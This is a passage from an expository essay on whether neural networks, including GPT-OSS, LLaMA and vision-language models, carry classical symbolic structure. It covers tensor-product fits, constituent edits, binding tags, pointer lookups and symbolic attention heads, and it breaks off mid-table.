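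McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. One network was a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder could read only the vector at the first position. They built it because an ordinary transformer has a vector for every letter, so none of its vectors has to hold more than one filler. With bidirectional roles, every combination of network and task averaged above 99% except the bottleneck transformer on reversal, which averaged 97.3%.

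The neighbour scheme always did worse than the bidirectional one, although it had 729 roles to adjust instead of 21, so better scores don't simply result from having more adjustable numbers. The bag of words did badly on all three tasks, but it fit reasonably well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort lists into alphabetical order, for which the original order is irrelevant. A network seems to depend on letters being bound to positions only when its task requires it.

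### From letters to sentences

Early results for real language were discouraging. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* and found excellent fits for networks that memorised lists of digits. When they applied it to four models that turned sentences into vectors, a bag of words did almost as well as any structured scheme on most tests. Those models apparently encoded which words a sentence contained but only part of their arrangement.

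Today's language models record much more of the arrangement. To apply DISCOVER to them, McCoy and colleagues needed a single vector that might represent a whole sentence, and they chose the one at the full stop. In the models they studied, each position can draw only on earlier text, so the full stop is the first position with information about the complete sentence. They trained a separate transformer, the reader, to reconstruct the preceding text from this vector alone. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it succeeded every time, in all seven models and at all five layers they examined. It usually reproduced more than 85% of word lists and more than 50% of complex sentences without error.

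They then gave the reader vectors from fitted equations. When the roles were subject, verb and object, the reader reconstructed every simple sentence. For lists, vectors built with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the models' own vectors, and much better than those built with a scheme in which each word's role was the word before it.

The complex sentences varied in grammar, so a word's place in the sentence no longer predicted its grammatical role. Roles based on counting words from both ends fitted much better than grammatical roles, even when the reader's task was to produce a grammatical analysis. The vectors at full stops therefore seem to store mainly word order. They contain bound pairs, but a role like "fifth from the left and fourth from the right" is not a grammatical role like subject, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant.

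The reader reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the middle-layer vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but, surprisingly, 96% from the equation's imitations of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors have a noisy version of the structure and the imitations a clean one. The imitations probably also do better because the equation receives the words of the sentence as input and so cannot have lost any of them.

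The full-stop experiments can't show that the language models use this structure themselves, because the reader was a new network trained for the purpose.

### Replacing a language model's view of its input

McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's internal vectors while it performed six tasks, to find out what the model uses. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three English grammar exercises: changing active sentences to passive, past tense to present, and statements to questions. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passives right, and scored above 96% on the other four tasks.

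The role scheme that worked best assumes that each token's vector contains that token and every earlier one. Each filler's role combines its own position with that of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role *subject noun, recorded at the verb*, and the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role *subject noun, recorded at the object noun*. Schemes in which each vector contained only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to hold several filler-role pairs at once.

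The equations replaced the vectors at all 25 layers for every token after the fixed instructions. GPT-OSS only had to write its answer from the substitutes. Its accuracy hardly changed, and the largest average drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

The arithmetic result also shows that GPT-OSS can multiply while producing its answer. In a problem like 7 + −6 × 3, the equation adds up a separate contribution from each number, so it has no term for the product of −6 and 3. After the substitution, GPT-OSS must have computed that product from the parts that the equation supplied. It may normally do some of this calculation earlier, while reading the problem.

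The evidence that the roles are specifically grammatical is weaker. On the three language tasks, a scheme that only counted words from both ends did nearly as well as the grammatical one and had somewhat fewer roles. Comparing scores can't show which scheme GPT-OSS relies on.

### Editing one constituent

If a trained network's vectors are sums of filler-role pairs, the kind of edit that turned "cats chase dogs" into "birds chase dogs" should work on them too. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, one subtracts the equation's vector for Z in third place from the network's vector for Q M Z, then adds the equation's vector for U in third place. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced edits of this kind, now known as constituent surgery. Constituent surgery calculates the change from the equation, so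 unlike patching, it needs no second run.

In the letter networks, McCoy and colleagues found that such edits almost always produced the intended output. In GPT-OSS, they tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, with a mean success rate of 90.3%. Some edits change a filler, such as replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Others keep the filler and change its role. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", one subtracts "polite" as an adjective of the object and adds "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then continue as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

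| Edit in GPT-OSS | What changes | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | filler | 97.8% |
| Replace an item in a Python list | filler | 99% |
| Change which function a program calls | filler | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | roles | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | role | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | role | 98.0% |
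| Move a relative clause from object to subject | many roles | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | many roles | 89.2% |

Most of these examples are above the overall mean, so some of the other types must have done considerably worse. Even so, they are good evidence for constituents in the looser sense of "tokened". The adjective's role is a component of the model's state that a researcher can change independently, with the predicted effect on what the model writes. The relative clauses are especially striking because moving one can require a verb inside it to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS made that change.

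These edits covered every vector that should contain the altered pair, including those at later words. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors at the word itself, changing fillers still worked almost as well, but changing roles succeeded much less often. The double roles suggest that this is because the vectors at later words each contain their own record of the word's role. If "polite" originally belonged to the object, an edit to the vectors at "polite" leaves those later records in place, and they continue to influence the answer.

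GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself, and its place in the structure across many tokens. On a classical machine's tape, the structure is just the arrangement of the symbols, so moving a symbol changes the structure. In GPT-OSS, the arrangement exists in many partial copies, and a researcher who changes it has to keep them consistent.

The edits also provide a better test of whether the roles are grammatical. Take these two changes:

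- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both changes move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but they differ grammatically. The first moves it from a phrase that modifies the subject to the object, and the second moves it from the object to a phrase that modifies the object. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, the edit calculated for one sentence should work equally well on the other.

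McCoy and colleagues ran 16 comparisons of this kind, half with passives and half with changes of tense. Edits applied to the sentence they were meant for succeeded at least 94% of the time. When the edits were swapped, they succeeded at most 7% of the time in 12 of the comparisons. The other four all involved relative clauses, and in those the swapped edits succeeded between 38% and 61% of the time. The roles in GPT-OSS are therefore largely grammatical, but word order still seems to have some influence in sentences with relative clauses.

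### Bound pairs or a list of features?

So far, every result is compatible with the scheme of separate features that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected, in which the codes for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have nothing in common. A tensor product equation can imitate that scheme because, if its filler and role vectors are large enough, W can assign an unrelated code to each filler-role pair.

To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted equations to data that left out certain pairs, then tested the equations on lists and sentences that contained those pairs. For example, the data might include C in every position except third. An equation can predict the missing pair from the others if the network combines a common vector for C with a common vector for third place, but not if each pair has its own arbitrary code, because the other pairs then provide no information about the missing one.

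An equation without systematic binding could still guess correctly, so the researchers calculated how often it would. Suppose a network copies lists, and the test list is A M C D Q W, where the pairings of A, C and D with their positions are new to the equation. At best, an equation without systematic binding can place M, Q and W correctly and identify A, C and D as the remaining letters. Those three letters can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, so it will guess the right order one time in six. With n new pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. A test with one new pair can't show systematic binding, because only one position is left and the baseline is 100%. With four new pairs, the baseline is about 4%.

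McCoy and colleagues tested this reasoning on two networks whose structure they knew in advance. One used true tensor products, and the other gave each filler-role pair a random code. Equations fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, which confirms that a high substitution score does not establish binding. On new pairs, the equations worked for the first network but failed completely for the second.

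Nearly all the trained networks behaved like the one with true tensor products. Average scores were well above the baseline in every letter experiment except one of the twelve, the ordinary transformer on interleaving. Scores for full stops were also well above it in all seven language models, except at the first layer in some cases. GPT-OSS scored well above it on every task but arithmetic. In preliminary runs with two new pairs, where the baseline is 50%, GPT-OSS's equations scored 94% on syllogisms, about 100% on programs and the three grammar tasks, and 43% on arithmetic.

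It isn't clear why arithmetic is different. The only fillers are the ten digits, and the experiment withheld three of them from each position, so the equation may have been fitted to too few examples. Or GPT-OSS may represent a number differently depending on its place in the calculation. In that case, its representations would be least classical in arithmetic, where its behaviour looks most like symbol manipulation.

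McCoy and colleagues also had to add a penalty that encourages the equation to use few dimensions, because otherwise the equation tended to learn a separate code for each pair. For full stops, the penalty raised scores with five new pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90% in three models that they used to choose its strength, against a baseline below 1%. The penalty doesn't seem able to create structure that isn't there, because equations fitted in the same way still failed on the network with random codes. But two equations can fit the same vectors about equally well even if only one has constituents that recur, and only testing on new pairs can tell them apart.

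### What other methods pick up

The distinction between bound pairs and separate codes affects how to read other interpretability work. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite a network's vectors as sums of a few entries from a long list of features, and researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. The list doesn't show how its entries are related, so "actor as subject" and "actor as object" could be two entries with no indication that both are about actors. *PolySAE* (2026) argues that this conflates atomic features with composed ones. For instance, a single feature for the word "administrators" hides the stem and suffix that make it up. The paper proposes a sparse autoencoder that also models how features interact.

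Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that several methods have been detecting parts of the same filler-role structure. They fitted tensor product equations to three language models and three models that produce sentence vectors, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". From these equations they derived substitutes for four standard methods:

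- A probe that identifies the subject amounts to unbinding the subject role. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the derived probe identified 99.7% of subjects, compared with 99.9% for a probe trained in the usual way.
- Additive analogies work because shared pairs cancel. The vector for "the lawyer will help the student" minus the one for "the doctor will help the student" leaves only the difference between lawyer and doctor as subject. Adding this to a different sentence about a doctor turns it into one about a lawyer.
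- A sparse autoencoder can have one feature for each filler-role pair. In the derived versions, a feature was more active on a sentence that contained its pair than on one that didn't at least 94% of the time, on average.
- Patching the subject of a sentence amounts to changing one pair. Edits calculated from the equations had almost the same effects as ordinary patching across layers and positions, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

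This unification is elegant, but most of it is weak evidence that constituents recur. All four methods would also work if each filler-role pair added its own fixed vector to a total, even if the vectors for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object were unrelated. A test by Zhang and McCoy is more relevant. When fitting equations to the sentence-vector models, they withheld seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position. On average, the equations accounted for 95% of the variation in vectors for sentences with the withheld pairs, compared with 97% for sentences with familiar pairs.

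Their equations fitted the language models less closely. At the full stop, they accounted for between 64% and 74% of the variation between vectors, leaving at least a quarter unexplained. Some of the rest may be noise or information unrelated to the sentence's structure. It could also include effects of particular combinations of words, which an equation that only adds up pairs can't express.

### What a successful equation leaves open

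In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the roles. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues wrote a procedure for each task that labelled every word with its position, so fitting the equation did not involve working out what a subject is. They did this to separate the question of how a network represents structure from the question of which structure it represents. But a poor score may only mean that the researchers didn't think of the right roles.

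Soulos and colleagues studied a recurrent network that translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. None of their six hand-made role schemes scored above 44%, but when they let a second network learn the roles, the score rose to about 95%. Someone who had tried only the obvious schemes would have wrongly concluded that the network's representations had no filler-role structure.

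A rich role scheme can also fit a network that uses a poorer one, because the equation can give several roles the same vector. Bidirectional roles, for example, will fit a network that only counts from the left. The best equations for the passive sentences had 1,130 roles, but GPT-OSS may distinguish fewer positions. Finding out which distinctions matter would require merging roles until the score fell, which McCoy and colleagues didn't attempt. They also point out that several other proposals for encoding structure in vectors are special cases of their equation, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses.

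More importantly for the classical question, the equations describe the finished vectors, not how a network produces them. Networks don't usually have a component that calculates tensor products, so their layers must produce these vectors in some other way. The edits show that later processing responds to a word's role, but not how that processing works. The evidence that constituents are present and recur is therefore much stronger than the evidence that operations apply to them by form. The evidence also comes from simple material, with sentences built from templates and tasks that a short symbolic program could solve. The roles were unanalysed labels, even for words inside relative clauses, so a good fit doesn't establish that phrases are themselves constituents.

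### Why don't these networks generalise better?

Networks often have trouble with familiar words in new positions, which they should handle easily if they combine fillers and roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which networks learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object.

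This is consistent with the test that withheld pairs, because that test withheld them only from the equation, and the network had trained on all of them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations they have encountered.

They illustrate the idea with word2vec, an early system that learned a vector for each word. Its vectors reportedly had regular relations, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". But word2vec is a table with a separate entry for every word, and the relations are regular only because training happens to push the entries into a consistent pattern. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its entry would have been arbitrary, however regular the others were.

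Language models are not lookup tables, and the suggestion remains a conjecture. One could test it by training a network on data in which "hedgehog" never appears as an object, fitting an equation to the network's vectors for the combinations that do appear, and comparing the vector the equation predicts for the missing combination with the one the network produces. If they differ, the regularity holds only for combinations in the training data, and Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that nothing guarantees systematicity in a network would stand.

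## How do models keep track of which property belongs to which thing?

Filler-role equations describe what a model's vectors contain, but not how the model finds the right item. Suppose a language model reads "Ann lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?" Both cities have the same role in their clauses, so the model has to pick the one that goes with Bob. Nothing it learned in training links this Bob to Rome, so the link must be in the activations it computes as it reads.

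### Binding by tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use tags, which they call binding IDs. In the running example, the mechanism would work like this:

1. As the model reads the first clause, it adds one vector to its representation of "Ann" and a companion vector to its representation of "Paris". These mark the two words as the first pair, and they would be the same for any other person and city.
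2. It marks "Bob" and "Rome" as the second pair in the same way.
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the city whose tag matches Bob's, and outputs "Rome".

The model represents person e in pair k as f(e) + b(k), and city a in pair k as g(a) + c(k). The terms f and g depend only on the word, and b and c only on the pair. So the tag for pair k consists of two vectors, b(k) for the person and c(k) for the city, rather than one vector copied onto both words.

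The main tests used LLaMA-30b, an early open-weight model, and sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a similar sentence about Bob and another country. To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vectors of words in the first name-country pair from those of words in the second, and averaged the result over 500 samples. The words varied at random, so their contributions cancelled out and left only the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags without changing the countries. The model should then answer as if Bob lived in Paris.

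| Edit | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the tags on the places | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the tags on the people | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

There were only two possible answers, so a score near zero means the model almost always gave the other person's city. The double swap is the best evidence for tags, because two edits that merely damaged the representations would not restore the right answers.

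The altered pairings also carried over into further reasoning. In one task, LLaMA-65b had to work out which colour Elizabeth likes from the country she lives in and a statement such as "The person living in Paris likes tan". It was right 73–79% of the time. Swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy to 24–28%, and swapping both sets restored it to 71–77%.

Tags from one task often worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in the capitals task with tags estimated from other tasks. They used three pairs, so guessing would give 33%. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 80% with tags from sentences about favourite foods, and 71% with tags from coloured shapes. It was 87% with tags from sentences like "Ann and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Italy respectively", which don't put each person next to the matching country. Tags from short biographies did much worse,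 at 47%.

Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia, but not in every task. On a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13b combined each option directly with its letter in the vector at the end of the option.

### Pointers and addresses

The tag experiments don't show how a model finds the matching tag. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and ran further tests on two other models. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to state what one character believes a container holds.

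They found a recurring pattern they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One, the address, goes into the vector at an earlier word, beside information that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, goes to the place where that information is needed. An attention head uses the pointer as its query and the address as its key, and when they match, it copies the stored information forward. This arrangement suits a system that processes text from left to right, because it has to store the information before the question appears.

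The reference information is order of mention, that is, whether a character or drink was mentioned first or second. In the Ann and Bob example, the process takes two lookups. The vector at "Rome" contains Bob's number (second person mentioned), which serves as an address, and Rome's own number (second city mentioned). The question brings a copy of Bob's number to the end of the text, where it matches the address at "Rome" and retrieves Rome's number. The model then uses Rome's number as a new pointer to retrieve the word "Rome".

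The most striking evidence is a patch that makes the model give an answer that is wrong for both stories. The original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story has different drinks, and the right answer is tea, which comes first. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the run on the second story into the run on the first. If this vector contains a drink, the model should answer "tea". If it contains a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer". Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore computes a pointer to the drink before it retrieves the drink itself.

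The tags encode order, which is compatible with what Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier, that a word's location hardly matters. They altered the position information that attention heads receive, so that the two people's vectors appeared to have traded places in the text, and the answers barely changed. A tag can record that Bob came second, and once it is part of Bob's vector, it stays there wherever the vector appears to be.

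Bindings sometimes have to change, as when Bob moves to Paris. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) identified a small group of attention heads that carry updated bindings forward. The binding information appears in both queries and keys in Gemma models, but mainly in keys in Llama models, so models can behave the same way without using exactly the same mechanism.

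### Longer lists

Most of these experiments used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20, and found that models retrieve items by three routes at once. For "Where does Bob live?", these are:

- By position: find the number of the clause about Bob, then take the city from the clause with that number.
- By content, which they call lexical: find the city whose vector has "Bob" attached to it.
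- By direct pointer, which they call reflexive: follow a pointer to the word "Rome" that an earlier step has already retrieved.

All three normally lead to Rome, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of texts in which they lead to different answers. Their materials were about things like favourite drinks, but the design translates easily to cities:

| | Clauses | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
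| Original | Ann – Paris, Bob – Rome, Carl – Cairo, Dana – Delhi | Where does Dana live? |
| Second text | Bob – Paris, Ann – Cairo, Carl – Rome, Dana – Delhi | Where does Ann live? |

The researcher copies the vector at the last token of the second run into the original run. If the model retrieves by position, it now answers Rome, because the second question is about clause two. If it retrieves by content, it answers Paris, because the second question is about Ann. If it uses a direct pointer, it answers Cairo, which is the answer to the second question. If the patch has no effect, the answer stays Delhi.

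Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Two of the models did all ten tasks, and the other seven did two. In lists of 20, the position signal almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the one it pointed to, which suggests that the signal was blurred rather than absent.

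The other two routes gave sharper signals, and which one the models used depended on word order. These models can attend only to earlier text. In "Bob lives in Rome", the model can store information about Bob when it processes "Rome", but it can't store information about Rome when it processes "Bob", because Rome hasn't appeared yet. Retrieval by content can therefore answer "Where does Bob live?" but not "Who lives in Rome?". The models relied on direct pointers for the second question.

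A pointer to Cairo is hard to distinguish from a copy of the answer "Cairo". To test which one the vector contained, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the patch with a second text whose answer did not occur in the original. When they patched the same layer as before, the model no longer gave the second text's answer, as one would expect if the vector contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, the model gave that answer, so by then the vector contained the answer itself.

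They then tested whether the three routes together predict the model's choices. Let p, l and r be the clauses that position, content and pointer select. The score of clause i is

Yᵢ = w · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + u(l) · [i = l] + v(r) · [i = r],

where N is a bell curve centred on p, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The curve's width and the weights u and v vary with place in the list. For Gemma-2-2b on one task, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

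A rule that always chose clause p scored 0.44, worse than treating all clauses as equally likely. That comparison somewhat understates the role of position, because the rule puts all its weight on one clause. With the bell curve but neither of the other routes, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word in the clause the question asked for. Position therefore contributes much to selecting the clause, but it does so imprecisely.

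Longer texts made the blurring worse. With a total of 10,000 tokens of filler spread between the clauses, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first clause, and retrieval by content weakened too. This may be part of why models often miss information in the middle of long documents. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that a single token's vector can represent both the current entity and the previous one, but that the models it examined made only limited use of the information about the previous one. Frontier models can do a task that seems to require that information, so they may have developed better ways to bind properties to entities.

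### What the order is an order of

"Second" could mean the second name, the second clause, or a certain distance back in the text. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, compared these possibilities in versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts listed facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat". Zhou measured how the vector at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Zhou then added the average change to the vector at the end of a new prompt that asked about the first fact.

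With four facts, edits of this kind made Qwen answer from the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma 54% and Llama 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. The names and foods were new. A vector estimated from sentences about eating also worked nearly as well on sentences about owning animals or visiting cities, after Zhou adjusted its length.

The relevant order was that of the facts rather than the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, in all three models, the model's state was closer to the typical state for the fact's number than to the typical state for the name's number. A test that added filler text between facts, so that order and distance predicted different results, also favoured order over distance.

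Zhou's measurements suggest that position becomes unreliable in longer lists because the vectors for successive facts lie along a chain, with the later ones closer together. Edits were less successful when the target was close to another fact's vector. In Qwen, the average success rate fell from 76% with four facts to 50% with six and 34% with eight.

Models learn this scheme during training. In early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions, the change between two questions depended on which people the questions named. By 42 billion tokens of training text, the change depended mostly on order of mention, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

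### Binding in images

A vision-language model has to solve the same problem for pictures. To tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, it has to match each colour to the right shape. In these models, a vision encoder divides the image into patches and converts them into vectors, which a language model processes together with the text.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses location as its tag. They showed the model several coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and it had to describe the remaining one. Around layer 19, the vectors at the end of the caption grouped by the location of the undescribed object, regardless of its appearance. From about layer 23, they grouped by its colour and shape. One set of attention heads apparently computes the location, and a set in slightly later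 layers uses it to retrieve the features.

To test this, Assouel and colleagues swapped the location tags of two objects in the keys that the later heads use. When asked for one object's colour, the model then gave the other's between 93% and 99% of the time. Swapping the tags only in earlier layers was far less effective.

The model made more mistakes when objects shared colours and shapes, and its location tags were weaker in those images. Replacing the weak tags with average tags from images of distinct objects recovered about half of the lost accuracy:

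| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, tags replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

So weak tags cause many of the errors, but something else must cause the rest. Assouel and colleagues could not explain why shared features weaken the tags.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) attributes binding errors in a related model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to interference. The pattern of similarities among the model's vectors fits a code with separate features for colour and shape (a correlation of 0.93) better than one with an independent representation for each combination (0.63). With separate features, a red square and a red circle share the feature for red, so attention can confuse the two objects. This would not happen if each combination had an unrelated code. The binding errors are therefore some evidence that the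 same constituents recur in different objects.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, studied five models and found that the vision encoder supplies most of the information about order and spreads it over the background as well as the objects. This makes the location tags less like labels attached to objects. Swapping only the patches that contained two squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the strips of image around them did. When the researchers removed the encoder's information about order, the language model built a weaker version in its middle layers.

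The encoder's signal also matters in ordinary photographs, where strengthening it across the whole image corrected 40% of one model's errors about spatial relations and 54% of another's. Random changes corrected 10% and 13%.

### Are these tags symbols?

Like symbols, tags do not depend on what they mark. Assouel and colleagues compare their location tags to a theory of human vision by Pylyshyn, Fodor's 1988 co-author, in which the mind tracks objects with indexes that do not describe them. A classicist can hardly object to such devices. It remains to be seen which classical conditions the tags satisfy.

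The first condition is that constituents are tokened. While the model represents that Bob lives in Rome, vectors for Bob and Rome are both present, and a researcher can edit each separately. Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, any suitable physical relation can join the parts of a representation, and having matching tags seems to qualify. But the representation is then spread over several positions in the text. In the lookback account, the vector at "Rome" contains Bob's number but no representation of Bob, so that vector alone does not contain the constituents of "Bob lives in Rome".

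The evidence for the second condition, that the same constituent recurs in every role, is mixed. Swapping tags moves a person from one pair to another without otherwise changing the representation. But most of these experiments don't move anything from one role to another, because people are always the residents and cities are always where they live, so the roles are clear without grammar. A tag that only numbers the facts cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", because both names belong to the first fact in each sentence.

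Zhou's experiment with sentences like "Alice loves Bob" comes closer to a test. The models answered questions such as "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?". Which fact the question was about and which of the two participants it asked for together explained 65% to 82% of the variation in the models' states. Edits that changed only the participant redirected the answer correctly in 52% of cases in Qwen, 65% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. The corresponding vectors were also similar for loving, trusting, helping, visiting and paying.

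That looks like a role that is independent of its filler. However, the sentences in the editing test were active, so the one who loves was always named first, and the two kinds of question also differ in wording. Passive sentences would help separate grammatical role from word order. The edits to GPT-OSS did separate them and showed that the roles were largely grammatical, but not how the model uses those roles to look things up.

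Defenders of a symbolic reading can reply that ordinary computers also use addresses to bind properties to things. A program might store Bob's city in memory location 7. The number 7 has no grammatical role and may only reflect the order in which the program created its variables. Nobody concludes from this that computers lack symbol structures. Prakash and colleagues also compare a lookback to following a pointer in a program.

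This is a good reply to the complaint that order of mention is not a grammatical role, because an address doesn't have to be one. But a program also needs a record of what each location is for, such as a data format in which the first field is a person and the second a city. Something other than the tags would have to provide that record. Computer addresses are also exact, so location 7 is no easier to confuse with location 8 than with location 700. But in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, accuracy fell to about chance when tags were too close together, and in long lists, models retrieving by position often pick a neighbouring clause instead of the right one.

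The third condition, that operations apply by form, has the most support. The same tags work for names and objects that were not used to estimate them, and often for different relations and tasks. The mixture of retrieval routes does not by itself count against this condition. Retrieval by content works for whatever name the question contains, so it is as general as retrieval by position, and the 1988 definition does not limit a system to one way of looking something up.

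The mixture makes it harder to say that the model implements a simple rule, such as "find the clause about this person and return the city", because that rule doesn't include weights that depend on the clause's position in the list. Under Guarini's definition, a system implements a rule only if the rule describes it completely and precisely, so these models do not implement this one. A classicist could still attribute the difference to limited memory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did for sentences that people find hard to follow. People also recall the beginning of a list better than the middle, and we don't usually conclude that they lack the rule for answering a question about it.

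## Do networks compute over variables, whatever fills them?

To answer "Where does Bob live?", a language model has to find a city that the text has already paired with Bob. Applying a rule to new material takes more than finding an existing pair. A reader of "cup tree cup" and "door lamp door" can see that "fish coin" should continue with "fish", because the third word in each group repeats the first. The rule is ABA, where A and B are variables that any two words can fill. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind to argue that seven-month-old infants process symbols.

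A network that completes the pattern may be computing over variables too, as the third classical condition requires, or it may be using some other method that happens to work for most words. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-70B two complete examples of a pattern and the first two words of a third. The pattern was either ABA or ABB, and the "words" were random tokens, so no association between them could help. The model got 95% right. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the work in turn:

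1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third word of each complete example. The head matches this word to an earlier one in the same example, but instead of copying the earlier word, it copies that word's place. The second "cup" matches the word in first place, so it receives the symbol A. In an ABB example, the third word would match the word in second place and receive the symbol B.
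2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the text. They attend to the third word of each complete example and copy its symbol, which amounts to predicting that the next word will be another A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the predicted symbol as a pointer into the unfinished example. They find the word that A stands for there, "fish", and copy it to the output.

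On this account, A is a kind of address, like the order tags that models use to keep track of people and cities. It means roughly "the word in first place".

To separate the symbols from the words, Yang and colleagues paired texts that have the same right answer under different rules:

| Rule | Text | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABA | cup tree cup, door lamp door, fish coin … | fish |
| ABB | tree cup cup, lamp door door, coin fish … | fish |

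Suppose one copies a head's output from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the output represents the word "fish", the answer should stay the same, because it is "fish" in both runs. If the output represents the symbol B, the model should now answer "coin", the second word of the unfinished example, although "coin" is wrong in both texts. Patching some early heads at the third words of the examples had this effect, as did patching some middle-layer heads at the end of the text. A second comparison kept the rule fixed and swapped the last two words, which changed the answer but not the symbol. In that comparison, patching a different group of heads, in later layers, changed the model's answer.

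The attention patterns also fitted the account. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, but removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did so only when hardly any heads were left.

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models. With ten examples, every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model did the task almost perfectly and had the three kinds of head in the expected order. Four versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

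The same three stages appeared in Llama-3.1-70B on two harder tasks. In one, the last letter of a string moves one step along the alphabet, so "i j k" becomes "i j l". Retrieval alone can't produce the answer, because the new letter isn't in the unfinished example. The model seems to fetch the old letter and then compute its successor in the components that process each position separately. A classical program would divide the work similarly, with a general rule for finding the letter and a stored table of the alphabet.

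The results were less consistent on the other task, which used analogies between synonyms or antonyms, such as "rich : poor". The symbolic induction heads that mattered most for synonyms tended to matter least for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63). So the model uses the same general strategy for both relations, but with partly different heads.

### How abstract are the symbols?

If a head's output represents only a symbol, it should be the same for every word with that symbol. Yang and colleagues compared outputs across texts in which words and symbols varied separately, and measured how well the similarities matched a grouping by symbol and a grouping by word:

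| Heads | Correlation with grouping by symbol | Correlation with grouping by word |
| --- | --- | --- |
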